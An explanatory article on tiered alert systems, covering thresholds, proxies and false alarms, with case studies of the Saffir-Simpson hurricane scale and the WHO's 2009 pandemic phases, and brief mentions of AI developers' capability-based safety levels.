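# Tiered alert levels: what they are keyed to and the responses they trigger

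## How a tiered alert system works

A tiered alert system ranks a danger using a few declared levels, or tiers, and ties actions to each one. Public authorities run such systems for storms, epidemics, volcanoes, terrorism and war, and since 2023 some artificial intelligence companies have run similar systems for their own models. The levels are labelled with numbers, colours or single words such as "elevated" and "severe".

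The main advantage of a tiered alert system is speed. Without a plan, officials have to work out what a danger is, how bad it could get and what to do about it as it arrives. A tiered system lets them settle much of this in advance. OCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, advises in guidance it developed in 2025 that action ahead of a disaster works best when everyone has already agreed on the activities and on the thresholds or decision rules that start them. The disadvantage is a loss of detail, since one word has to stand for a complicated situation. The Institute of Medicine's *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a planning guide for American hospitals and emergency services, compares hearing only that a trigger has been reached to finding a tripped circuit breaker, from which a building supervisor learns that there may be a problem but not what it is.

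### The five parts

In a hypothetical city where a respiratory virus is spreading, hospitals can admit at most 200 patients a day with the disease. The city's plan has green, amber and red levels. Amber begins when the seven-day average of new admissions reaches 20 a day, and red begins when it reaches 50. The health commissioner announces each change. At amber, hospitals postpone routine surgery and care homes limit visitors. At red, the city closes bars, theatres and gyms. Red ends once the average has stayed under 30 for fourteen days.

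Daily admissions are the *trigger variable*, the quantity or judgement that determines which level applies. The numbers 20 and 50 are *thresholds*, the values at which the level changes. The commissioner is the *declaring body*, and the announcement is the *declaration*. The postponed surgery and the closures are *bound responses*, actions that a plan, contract or law ties to a level in advance. The fourteen-day condition is the *stand-down rule*.

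A red threshold of 50 looks timid in a city whose hospitals can take 200. But suppose admissions double every week, and closures need two weeks to show up in the figures because people who already have the virus go on falling ill. A city that acts at 50 will see 100 a week later and 200 the week after that, which is exactly what its hospitals can bear. In general, if C is the capacity, L the delay before a response works and D the doubling time, the latest safe threshold is

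$$T = C / 2^{L/D}$$

The result is very sensitive to D. If admissions double every five days instead of every seven, they climb to nearly 350 with the same threshold of 50. (They climb slightly higher still because the seven-day average trails the daily count.) GSDRC's *Triggers to scale up assistance in advance of shocks*, a briefing for British aid officials, recommends conservative thresholds on the grounds that crises worsen exponentially rather than gradually.

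Planners can also base thresholds on response capacity. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of an ambulance service with 15 staffed vehicles. About a third are free at any time and each can carry two patients, so the service can move ten people at once. The guide suggests that the service activate its disaster plan when there are more than ten significantly injured victims. For a surrounding region with 200 staffed vehicles, a similar calculation gives a figure of 125 victims. The same motorway crash would therefore raise the alert level in one place but not in another, which makes sense locally but makes it harder to use a single national scale.

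Who declares the alert level matters most when the variable needs interpreting. The Institute of Medicine tells planners to decide in advance who receives the data, who analyses it and who may act on it. An outsider may still read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low.

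Most fields have their own name for the pairing of a threshold with an action. Hospital planners speak of triggers and tactics. In AI policy the usual term is "if-then commitment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that adds security, deployment controls and monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction.

A level can end when the variable falls below a threshold, when a set period runs out, or when somebody decides to end it. The city uses a threshold, which is lower for ending a level than for starting it. This arrangement, known as hysteresis, stops the level from switching back and forth repeatedly. The Institute of Medicine argues that the withdrawal of emergency resources should not depend on a preset trigger, because a drop in calls to a hotline may be temporary. American banking law does use a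 preset rule. Under *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, a company that controls a bank short of capital must guarantee the bank's recovery plan until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. A period that long addresses much of the Institute's concern about false recoveries, but it also keeps the guarantee in place for a year after the bank may have stopped needing it.

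### Three strengths of binding

The same banking statute ties responses to levels in different ways. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs losses. Some consequences are *automatic*. For example, a bank may not pay a management fee to whoever controls it if the payment would leave it undercapitalised. Others are *presumptive*, meaning they apply unless someone with authority overrides them. An undercapitalised bank may not open a branch, buy another company or enter a new line of business unless the regulators approve. The regulator may also force the sale of a subsidiary or order a new election of directors if it judges the step necessary. This is close to an *advisory* level, which gives officials a reason to act but leaves the decision to them.

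In the invented city, an automatic rule would close the bars at midnight on the day the average reached 50. A presumptive rule would close them unless the mayor signed an exemption. Under an advisory rule, the commissioner would declare red and recommend closure, and the mayor would decide. If the mayor did nothing, the bars would close under the automatic and presumptive rules but stay open under the advisory one. The presumptive rule would also create a signed record of any decision to keep them open.

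The case for automatic responses is strongest when time is short and the data are certain. If fire breaks out on a hospital ward, staff move the patients to the next smoke-free compartment without deliberating first. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action* describes humanitarian schemes that also work automatically, in which donors set funds aside beforehand and release them as soon as a forecast crosses an agreed threshold. The Institute of Medicine concedes that a preset response may commit too much or too little to the incident at hand. It prefers expert judgment when there is time to think or there are several indicators to weigh.

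One compromise planners have found is to make the decision process automatic but leave the choice of measure open. When a hospital has no ventilators left, the Institute of Medicine would have the incident commanders meet immediately with specialists and suppliers, but would not have doctors start rationing ventilators right away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a similar change that the AI developer made in 2024, when a capability that had automatically triggered stronger safeguards became a checkpoint for further evaluation. IFHV, a humanitarian research institute in Bochum, describes multi-step triggers for aid that combine forecasts with assessments by local expert committees.

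A single declaration can also bind different people to different degrees. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) made the American terrorism alert binding on the federal executive and "suggested, although voluntary" for everyone else. Some systems practise *decoupling*, in which one body declares the level and another separately decides how to respond. The American volcano alert system works roughly this way. According to *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*, scientists issue levels that correspond to volcanic activity, and civil authorities manage the hazard.

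### Why the trigger variable is nearly always a proxy

City officials want to limit deaths, lasting illness and the number of patients whom hospitals cannot treat. But deaths come weeks after infection, so an alert keyed to them would come too late. The city therefore uses hospital admissions as a *proxy*, a variable that officials can measure in place of the harm they want to limit.

Sometimes nobody can observe the harm at all when the decision falls due. Anterola, Ball and colleagues make the structure of the problem explicit in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For the misuse of AI in cyberattacks they write the expected harm from one type of attack as

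$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. A developer can run a model through a test of hacking skill in an afternoon. The score is evidence about P and perhaps about N, and the rest has to come from estimates that Anterola and colleagues themselves offer only as illustrations. Regulators have sometimes settled for something still further from the harm and still easier to count. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations.

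One weakness of a proxy is that the same reading can accompany very different amounts of harm. In 2011 a single storm system produced a tornado that devastated Joplin, Missouri, and another that struck a neighbourhood of Minneapolis. Both fit the description "tornado on the ground in a city". Joplin went straight to its crisis plans, but the Institute of Medicine reports that no hospital or ambulance service in Minneapolis activated a disaster plan, because early reports indicated mostly minor injuries.

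The other way is more troublesome, because the emergency itself can break the link. As the invented city's wards fill up, doctors send milder cases home. Admissions, the trigger variable, then level off because beds are short, which makes it look as though the epidemic has peaked when it hasn't.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Since no proxy tracks the harm perfectly, every threshold produces errors. An error is either a *false alarm*, when the level is raised but no serious harm follows, or a *missed alarm*, when serious harm occurs without the level being raised. Suppose that infections rise in the city on 100 occasions over the years, and that 10 of these would turn dangerous if the city did nothing. With a low threshold, the city raises the level on 9 of the 10 dangerous occasions, but also on 30 of the 90 harmless ones. With a high threshold, it raises the level on only 5 of the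 harmless occasions, but on only 6 of the dangerous ones.

With the low threshold, the city has 39 alarms, of which fewer than one in four is real, and misses one dangerous situation. With the high threshold, it has 11 alarms, of which more than half are real, but misses four dangerous situations. Moving from the high threshold to the low one therefore catches three more dangerous situations but adds 25 false alarms, or a little over eight for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless closure does compared with an overwhelmed hospital, a comparison that forecasters formalise as the cost-loss rule.

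The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare the danger is. If only one situation in 100 is dangerous and the low threshold stays exactly as sensitive as before, the city raises about 33 false alarms per 100 situations and has a nine-in-ten chance of catching the dangerous one. Roughly one alarm in 38 is then real, even though the measurement has not got worse.

The Institute of Medicine advises that some over-response is appropriate when a threshold is rarely reached, especially if delay could lead to deaths, and that frequently used triggers need refining. This advice concerns how often the alarm goes off, which can differ from how often the danger occurs, because a sensitive trigger may go off constantly even when the danger is rare.

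Changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed outbreaks, or the reverse. To reduce both, the city needs a better indicator, perhaps virus levels in sewage considered alongside hospital admissions. It also needs honest records, which are hard to keep because a closure that prevented a disaster looks much like an unnecessary one afterwards.

### What to key a level to

Real systems differ on every one of these points.

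| System | Trigger variable | Who declares | Bound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane categories (US) | Sustained wind speed | National Hurricane Center | None in itself; local officials decide on evacuation |
| WHO pandemic phases (2009) | Geographic spread of a new influenza virus | WHO Director-General | Steps in national plans; some vaccine contracts |
| COVID-19 levels | Cases, admissions or hospital beds, depending on the place | National, regional or city government | Limits on gatherings and businesses, often with legal force |
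| Terrorism threat level (UK) | Expert judgement of how likely an attack is | Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre | None automatic; others choose the security measures |
| Colour code (US, 2002–2011) | Judgement of an attack's probability and gravity | Attorney General, later the Secretary of Homeland Security | Protective measures at federal agencies; voluntary elsewhere |
| Military readiness (US DEFCON) | Judgement of the military threat | Senior defence leadership | Preset readiness steps for the forces |
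| Volcano alert levels (US) | Volcanic activity | Geological Survey scientists | None in itself; civil authorities decide |
| AI safety levels | What a model is able to do | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards the company plans for itself; stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry |

Alert systems may differ even within one field. WOVO's *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* explains that volcano observatories share no international standard, apart from colour codes for aviation, because volcanoes, monitoring equipment and the needs of local people vary. An alert level that is only advisory can still influence decisions. Winson and colleagues (2014) point out that a change in a volcano's level often has strong implications for exclusion zones, evacuation and the return of residents, whatever the rules say about who decides.

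People who design and study these systems disagree about what a level should be keyed to and how closely action should be tied to it.

Alert systems keyed to different things can assign different levels to the same facts. A figure in *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, a paper on the revision of New Zealand's alerts, compares scales based on different things. A scale based on risk sets different boundaries between levels for a volcano on an empty island and one inside a city, even if both are equally active. Anterola and colleagues find the same split among AI companies, where one model could meet a threshold that OpenAI defines by capability but not one that Google DeepMind defines by added harm. Those who favour a measurable variable want something that outsiders can check. Others argue that people need to know about the harm, and that a precise measurement of the wrong quantity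 can mislead them.

The argument for tying responses firmly to alert levels is that officials under pressure will otherwise find reasons to wait. The worry is that they will break or rewrite a commitment that proves too hard to keep. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its commentary on one such rewriting, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Papale raises a more basic doubt in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, arguing that the levels imply more predictive power than volcanologists' knowledge of the volcano supports. If that is right, and if it holds beyond volcanoes, a better trigger variable or a firmer rule would not be enough to fix the system.

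## Levels keyed to one measured quantity: hurricane categories

Hurricane categories are alert levels keyed to a single physical quantity. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates a storm from 1 to 5 based only on its maximum sustained wind speed, which is the highest one-minute average wind anywhere in the storm, at a height of 10 metres and clear of buildings and trees. The category does not depend on where the storm is heading or how many people live there. The Center, which forecasts Atlantic hurricanes for the US government, has kept to wind despite years of argument that wind is the wrong thing to rate.

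### The original scale

Herbert Saffir, a structural engineer from the Miami area, drew up the scale in 1969 to describe what a hurricane's wind would do to buildings. Until then, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, hurricanes were classed only as major or minor. In the early 1970s Robert Simpson, then the Center's director, added a typical central pressure and a typical storm surge to each category. Storm surge is the rise in the sea that a storm causes above the normal tide. Forecasters of the time could measure pressure more easily than wind, so they could use it to help assign the category.

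The National Park Service's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Scale* lists the values that Simpson's version tied together. They appear here beside the present wind ranges.

| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Original surge (feet) | Original central pressure (millibars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 4–5 | 980 or more |
| 2 | 96–110 | 6–8 | 965–979 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 9–12 | 945–964 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 13–18 | 920–944 |
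| 5 | 157 or more | over 18 | below 920 |

The wind ranges have barely changed since. According to a 2012 version of the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* page, the Center widened Category 4 by one mile an hour at each end to simplify conversions between units, which did not alter any storm's category.

The surge column was the troublesome one because someone whose house stood ten feet above sea level could look up Category 2, find a surge of 6 to 8 feet, and reasonably conclude that the water would not reach the house.

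### Why surge does not follow wind

A hurricane produces almost no surge in deep water. The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Overview* explains that the winds turning around the eye create a vertical circulation in the ocean, which nothing interrupts in deep water. Near the coast, the sea floor blocks this circulation, so water that can no longer move down moves up and inland.

A textbook approximation shows how little of this the category captures. For a steady wind blowing straight at the shore, the height of the surge is roughly

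$$\eta \approx \frac{\rho_a C_d\, v^2\, W}{\rho_w\, g\, h}$$

where v is the wind speed, W the width of shallow water that the wind blows across and h the depth of that water. (The remaining terms are the densities of air and water, a drag coefficient of about 0.002 and gravity.) A wind of 50 metres a second, just inside Category 3, raises the sea by about 3 metres if it crosses 100 kilometres of water 20 metres deep. If the water is 60 metres deep, the same wind raises it by only 1 metre. And a Category 1 wind of 35 metres a second gets back to about 3 metres if it has 200 kilometres of the shallower water to work on.

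Real surges depend on more than this. The Center's overview lists the other influences:

- **Size.** A larger storm pushes on a larger area of sea, and its strong winds blow over any one place for longer.
- **Forward speed.** A fast storm raises a higher surge at the shoreline, while a slow one drives water farther inland. Which of two storms is worse can therefore depend on how far from the beach somebody lives.
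- **Angle of approach.** A storm that meets the coast head-on usually raises more water than one that arrives at a slant or runs parallel to the shore.
- **The sea floor.** Off Louisiana and Mississippi the bottom deepens gradually, which allows a high surge. Off southeast Florida it drops away quickly.
- **The coastline.** Surge is higher in an inward curve such as Apalachee Bay in Florida than on an outward one such as North Carolina's Outer Banks. Barrier islands, inlets and rivers complicate it further.

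The low pressure at the storm's centre also raises the sea, but the National Weather Service calls this effect minimal compared with the wind's.

Three hurricanes within five years showed how far the old surge column could be out.

| Hurricane | Category at landfall | Surge the old scale gave | Actual peak surge | Category that surge matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charley (2004), southwest Florida | 4 | 13–18 ft | 6–7 ft | 2 |
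| Katrina (2005), Louisiana | 3 | 9–12 ft | 26 ft to over 30 ft | 5 |
| Ike (2008), upper Texas coast | 2 | 6–8 ft | 15–20 ft | 4 or 5 |

The figures for Charley and Ike come from NOAA (2010), the federal agency that runs the Weather Service. For Katrina, the Park Service gives more than 30 feet in some areas, while *A new tropical cyclone surge index* gives a peak of 8 metres (26 feet). Survey teams had to estimate the height for Ike afterwards because the sea covered the Bolivar Peninsula so completely that it left no exact measurements.

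Charley was compact and Ike was very large, but they struck different coasts, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of geography. Katrina and Camille, a Category 5 hurricane in 1969, are a better comparison because they hit the same region. Eos (2015), an earth science magazine, reports that Katrina's hurricane-force winds reached twice as far from the centre as Camille's, and that Katrina pushed four times as much water toward the shore despite being two categories lower.

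### The case for wind alone

In February 2010 the Center removed surge, pressure and flooding from the scale. According to the National Weather Service's *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season* (2010), the Center did this to reduce confusion, because surge depends on a "unique combination" of the storm's properties, the depth of the water near the shore and the local terrain.

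A storm has one category at a time, and everyone in its path gets the same one, so the category should be based on a property of the storm rather than of the place it is about to hit. Chris Landsea, who led the revision, told Claims Journal that if Ike had come ashore at Daytona Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast, its surge would have been only about 8 feet. The old scale gave that figure for Category 2. No adjustment to the old surge figures would therefore have worked for both coasts.

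Removing storm surge from the scale also let the Center be more exact about wind. Five wind engineers supplied new descriptions of damage, from snapped branches and mobile homes losing their roof coverings in Category 1 to total roof failure in Category 5. However, Landsea expected less damage than described in Florida and the Carolinas, where building codes are strictest.

Physical measurements are also useful in contracts. Some catastrophe bonds, through which insurers and governments pass disaster risk to investors, pay out automatically when a storm's wind or pressure crosses a set threshold, regardless of the damage. Nobody has to wait for loss adjusters or argue about severity. It would be hard to write such a contract around a forecaster's overall impression of danger.

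Many people who commented on the new scale asked for a second scale for storm surge. The Center answered in 2012 that it did not believe such scales would be "helpful or effective at conveying the storm surge threat". Landsea had already called the idea impractical because too many variables differ from place to place. Ike, for example, would have needed a surge category of 4 or 5 at Bolivar and perhaps 2 at Daytona Beach. If each stretch of coast needs its own category, forecasters could just as well announce the depth of the water there.

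From the 2009 season, the National Hurricane Center gave surge forecasts in feet above ground level, so that residents could compare them with the height of their own doorsteps. It added maps of likely flooding in 2014 and a separate storm surge watch and warning in 2017. Bill Read, the Center's director at the time of the 2010 revision, had pointed out that one advantage of a separate warning is that it can cover places threatened by surge but outside the hurricane warning area.

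### What kills people in hurricanes

The main objection to basing the categories on wind is that wind causes few of the deaths. Brennan, Brown and Pope, two officials of the Center and a Weather Service hydrologist, break down by cause the direct deaths in the United States, which are those due to the storm's physical forces.

| Cause | Share of direct deaths, 1963–2012 | Share of direct deaths, 2013–2022 |
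|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |

The figures exclude Hurricane Maria's victims in Puerto Rico because their causes of death were not definitely known. Many of the surf deaths happened on beaches hundreds of miles from the storm, where its category did not indicate the danger.

The fall from 49% to 11% can't be credited to the new surge warnings, because surge deaths are concentrated in a few storms. Muller, Idzik and colleagues (2026), in *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, found that only 3% of storms between 1963 and 2024 killed more than one person by surge. Katrina accounts for about three quarters of all direct hurricane deaths in the continental United States from 1988 to 2018, so a decade without a similar storm will look like progress even if forecasts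 and warnings don't improve. Hurricane Ian's surge killed 41 people in Florida in 2022, when the new warnings were already in place. Over the whole period from 1963 to 2024, Muller and colleagues attribute 36% of deaths to rain flooding and 33% to surge.

Wind can cause far more than 8% of deaths, though. Hurricane Helene's wind directly killed 65 people in 2024, nearly all of them under falling trees. EarthSky reports that this was the highest direct wind toll from a tropical system in the United States since 1963. Rain flooding from Helene killed 94 people, and surge killed 14.

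Brennan and colleagues found that indirect deaths were almost as numerous as direct ones between 2013 and 2022. People died of carbon monoxide from badly placed generators, of heat after the storm, or for lack of medical care. Three quarters of these deaths followed major hurricanes (Category 3 and above), although major hurricanes made up only 8 of the 21 hurricane landfalls since 2012. Wind brings down power lines, and many of these deaths result from long power cuts. The category is a much better proxy for indirect deaths than one would expect from the drowning figures.

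### Pressure as a better single number

Even if a category should rest on one physical quantity, that quantity need not be wind. Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Surface Pressure a More Skillful Predictor of Normalized Hurricane Damage*, argue for the pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They compared how well pressure and wind ranked 165 hurricane landfalls in the continental United States between 1900 and 2018 by the estimated cost of each if it struck today. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

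| What is being predicted | Pressure | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Damage, all landfalls, 1900–2018 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Damage, Texas to Florida | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Damage, Georgia to Maine | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Damage, all landfalls, 2007–2018 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Direct deaths, 1988–2018 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The contrast is largest for 2007–2018, but that period includes just 15 hurricanes, among them Ike and Sandy, the two most notable cases in which wind was a poor guide. The regional split is more informative. From Texas to Florida, the contrast is too small to be statistically significant. North of Florida it is large, and Klotzbach and colleagues suggest this is because hurricanes tend to grow as they move toward the pole.

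Growth matters because central pressure, a single reading, reflects a storm's size as well as its wind. For a given wind speed, a broad storm has lower pressure than a compact one. Klotzbach, Needham and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum pressure outperforms maximum wind speed in predicting hurricane storm surge*, found that peak surge correlates more strongly with pressure (−0.78) than with wind (0.68). Low pressure itself hardly lifts the sea, but it predicts surge because bigger storms have lower pressure and push more water.

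Researchers also disagree about how well wind can be measured. Landsea said pressure was removed from the scale because aircraft can now fly into the winds and measure them. Klotzbach and colleagues reply that surface wind is still mostly estimated. The strongest one-minute wind may blow in a small patch of the storm that no aircraft crosses, and many anemometers fail in winds above 50 knots. In a simulation they cite, even a perfectly placed anemometer would read 10–20% too low on average. For major hurricanes at landfall, forecasters put the uncertainty in wind speed at about 10 knots, while the categories are only 13 to 24 knots wide. For pressure, the uncertainty is 3.6 millibars, and the proposed categories are 15 to 20 millibars wide.

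Forecasters rated Hurricane Michael Category 4 when it hit Florida in 2018, then raised it to Category 5 after the season. After the upgrade, Klotzbach and colleagues estimated a 72% chance that its wind had reached Category 5, compared with a chance of more than 99.9% that it was Category 5 on their pressure scale. The uncertainty about wind weakens the Center's position where it should be strongest, since much of the appeal of a measured quantity is that people can agree on the measurement.

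One proposal would keep five categories but set the thresholds by pressure, so that each category holds about as many Atlantic storms as it does now. Hurricanes with a pressure of 960 millibars or below would count as major, which would raise the number of major hurricanes among past landfalls from 67 to 80. These would include all 25 hurricanes that did at least $20 billion of damage in today's terms, three of which (Ike, Sandy and Florence) are not major on the wind scale. The median damage from a major hurricane would fall only from $10.8 billion to $10.4 billion, so the added storms would not obviously be false alarms.

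A pressure-based category would rank storms better by their total damage, but it would no longer show directly what the wind will do to a particular house. Sandy, for example, would go from Category 1 to Category 4. That fairly reflects the harm it did, but its winds were only about 75 miles an hour, and Category 4 currently means that well-built homes are expected to lose most of their roofs. In response to the complaint that the public doesn't understand pressure, Klotzbach told InsuranceNewsNet, "I don't think people really understand wind."

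Neither variable measures rain. Hurricane Harvey directly killed 68 people in 2017, and 65 of them died in freshwater floods in Texas. Rainfall in a given place depends heavily on how slowly the storm moves, which central pressure does not measure.

### Rival scales

Other researchers have tried to include the missing dangers in the rating. Mark Powell, formerly of NOAA's Hurricane Research Division, proposed a scale based on *integrated kinetic energy*, the total energy of the wind across the storm. It runs from 0 to 5.99, and Katrina would have scored 4.9. George Holland, James Done and colleagues devised a ten-point scale of damage potential on which Katrina scores 6.6. Lakshmi Kantha of the University of Colorado proposed publishing several ratings side by side, one for intensity and others for hazards such as surge.

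Kantha also wants categories to include decimals, because a difference of one mile an hour at a boundary can move a storm a whole category. Hurricane Ike came ashore with winds of 110 miles an hour, one short of Category 3 and a difference well within measurement error. Decimals would make such jumps less misleading, but any plan that ties an action to "Category 3" would still need a cutoff.

Most of these scales depend on how far a storm's winds extend, and the data on that are poor. Klotzbach and colleagues note that the definitive Atlantic record has included carefully reviewed wind radii only since 2004, and the estimates are still uncertain by about 20% for landfalling storms. This makes a size-based scale hard to test on past hurricanes.

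The *Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale*, which Bloemendaal and colleagues published in 2021, combines wind, surge and rainfall. It matches historical losses better than the wind scale does, but not always by much. Vessey, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data*, point out that it raises Sandy only from Category 1 to Category 2, even though Sandy's losses come to about $70 billion in today's terms. The rating is low relative to the losses because Sandy hit New York, and the scale does not include the value of the buildings in a storm's path.

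Vessey and colleagues therefore add the buildings. Their model combines pressure, rainfall and an estimate of the share of buildings damaged, and it sorts storms into five "loss categories". Across 106 past landfalls its typical error was $7.0 billion, compared with $26.4 billion using pressure alone and $35.6 billion using wind alone. It put 70% of storms in the right loss category, and the existing scale managed 55%. These results flatter the model somewhat, because Vessey and colleagues chose its weights to fit the same storms on which they then scored it. When they used other methods and predicted each storm from the remaining ones, the error was $17 billion to $19 billion, still a clear improvement. They offer the scale mainly to insurers and disaster agencies, as a complement to the wind categories. It gives up the property that the Center prizes, since the category would depend on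 where the storm lands. (Public warnings graded by expected impact make the same trade.)

The best-known proposal instead refines the wind scale itself. Kossin and Wehner (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale*, object that Category 5 has no upper limit while global warming is making the strongest storms stronger. Contant (2024) reports that their hypothetical Category 6 would begin above 309 kilometres an hour (192 miles an hour). According to Wehner and Kossin's data page, *Category 6 tropical cyclones*, five recent storms reached it.

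Adding a category above 5 is a sensible way to describe a changing climate, but it would do little as an alert level. Category 5 already means total roof failure and places left uninhabitable for months, and it is hard to think of a precaution that a household should take in winds of 195 miles an hour but not at 160. The new category would not help warn people about flooding either. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *You’re gonna need a bigger number* notes that the paper stopped short of calling for the new category, and quotes Wehner as saying that the scale is "not all that good for warning the public".

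### The Center's reply

The Center largely agrees with its critics about what the category leaves out. Jamie Rhome of its storm surge unit told Eos in 2015 that the team was "effectively de-emphasizing" the scale and giving each hazard its own means of communication. On this view, building a better composite number is a mistake, because surge threatens the shore while rain can kill people in mountains far inland. A family cannot tell from a single rating, however well it predicts total damage, which hazard is coming or whether to leave.

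This reply is stronger against composite scales than against a pressure scale, which would replace only the headline number and leave the separate surge and flood warnings as they are. The Center can still defend wind because its damage descriptions depend on it, but then the category rates wind damage and should not be the main thing people hear about a storm. Critics say it still is. Jennifer Collins of the University of South Florida, who backs the severity scale, warns that people who hear "only a tropical storm or Category 1" often see no cause for concern. An experiment published in 2025 tested how people judge storms under a new classification.

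The argument continued in the summer of 2026. Yanez (2026), a chief meteorologist writing for a Houston television station, called in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?* for the hurricane scale to be updated, as the tornado scale has been. In the same week, WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026) still described the severity scale as a proposal. The Center has meanwhile changed how it presents its own scale. In 2012, its page described the categories as a rating based on sustained wind speed and mentioned surge only in a note about the proposed surge scale. The later version first states that the rating covers only wind, then adds that a hurricane of any category can bring deadly surge, floods and tornadoes that may require evacuation.

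## Levels keyed to geographic spread: the WHO pandemic phases

From 1999 until 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, ranked the danger of an influenza pandemic in numbered phases that applied to the whole world at once. In the version it introduced in 2009, the upper phases depended on how widely a new virus was spreading from person to person, regardless of how much harm it did. The only real test of this version was that year's H1N1 pandemic, known as swine flu.

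### The six phases

The criteria below come from WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009). The summary of actions comes from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), in which an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reviewed how WHO handled the pandemic.

| Phase | Criterion | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people | Countries write and rehearse their plans |
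| 2 | An animal influenza virus has infected people | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | An animal or human-animal reassortant virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not pass between people well enough to sustain community-level outbreaks | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified human-to-human transmission of such a virus, able to sustain community-level outbreaks | The affected country tries to contain the virus; others get ready |
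| 5 | Sustained community-level outbreaks of the same virus in at least two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans; others prepare for its imminent arrival |
| 6 | The phase 5 criterion, plus sustained community-level outbreaks in at least one country of another WHO region | As in phase 5 |

A reassortant is a virus with genes from more than one influenza virus, and it can arise when two influenza viruses infect the same animal. WHO also named several stages for the period after the first wave of infections.

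The thresholds for phases 5 and 6 depend on WHO's six regions, which are administrative units. In 2009 Malaysia and Singapore belonged to one region and neighbouring Indonesia to another, so sustained outbreaks in those three countries would have meant phase 6. Sustained outbreaks in every country from Canada to Argentina would have meant only phase 5, because the Americas are a single region.

### What changed in 2009

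WHO published its first pandemic plan in 1999, two years after the bird flu virus H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong. Under that plan, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new subtype of influenza virus had caused several outbreaks in one country, had spread to others, and seemed likely to cause serious illness and death in at least part of the population. Subtypes are named after two proteins on the virus's surface, the H and the N in "H5N1".

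The 2005 plan also required a new subtype, according to a comparison of the two plans by HPSC, Ireland's disease surveillance centre. Officials had to assess the risk of a pandemic to choose between phases 3, 4 and 5. They could consider how fast the virus was spreading, where it had reached, how ill it made people and whether it carried genes from human strains.

In 2009 WHO replaced this assessment with criteria based on "observable phenomena". GMA News' *WHO Pandemic Phases*, a reprint of part of the guidance, gives WHO's reason, which was to make the phases more precise and easier to understand. WHO also stopped requiring a new subtype, so an animal virus or a reassortant was now enough. (Critics later accused WHO of dropping severity from the definition as well.)

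The change in wording mattered for the virus that appeared that spring. Other H1N1 viruses already circulated as seasonal flu, so the new H1N1 virus was not, strictly speaking, a new subtype, but it was a reassortant of several viruses found in pigs. The new wording makes better biological sense because a pandemic depends on whether people are immune to the virus rather than on the name of its subtype. Scientists found within weeks that seasonal flu vaccination did not protect people against the new virus.

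WHO posted the new phases on 25 April 2009, the day its expert advisers first met about the outbreak, and the timing looked suspicious. In *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, Director-General Margaret Chan (2010) replied that, after two years of consultations, WHO had settled the definitions in February, when nobody had a new strain of H1N1 in mind. WHO had also put a draft online the previous autumn and received more than 600 comments.

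### From phase 3 to phase 6

The new virus was spreading in Mexico by early March 2009, but the outbreaks looked like the end of an ordinary flu season. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that samples from Mexican patients contained the same virus as samples from two sick children in California.

Two days later Chan consulted an Emergency Committee of outside experts. They advised that the outbreak was a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, a legal category separate from the phases, but wanted more information before leaving phase 3. By 27 April, Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom had also confirmed cases, and the committee advised moving to phase 4. On 29 April Chan spoke to only its chair, vice-chair and rapporteur. They agreed that the outbreak had technically already reached phase 5, because people were transmitting the virus in two countries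 of the same region, and WHO raised the level to phase 5, two phases higher than four days earlier.

The next step, to phase 6, took 43 days. At WHO's annual assembly in May, several countries made what John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, called "quite an impassioned plea" not to declare phase 6 without good evidence of sustained transmission elsewhere. By 18 May Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom, all outside the Americas, had each confirmed more than 100 cases. But phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in the community, which case counts alone could not establish. Mackenzie recalled that the experts wanted to be "absolutely certain", partly because phase 6 had other consequences, including for some countries' vaccine contracts.

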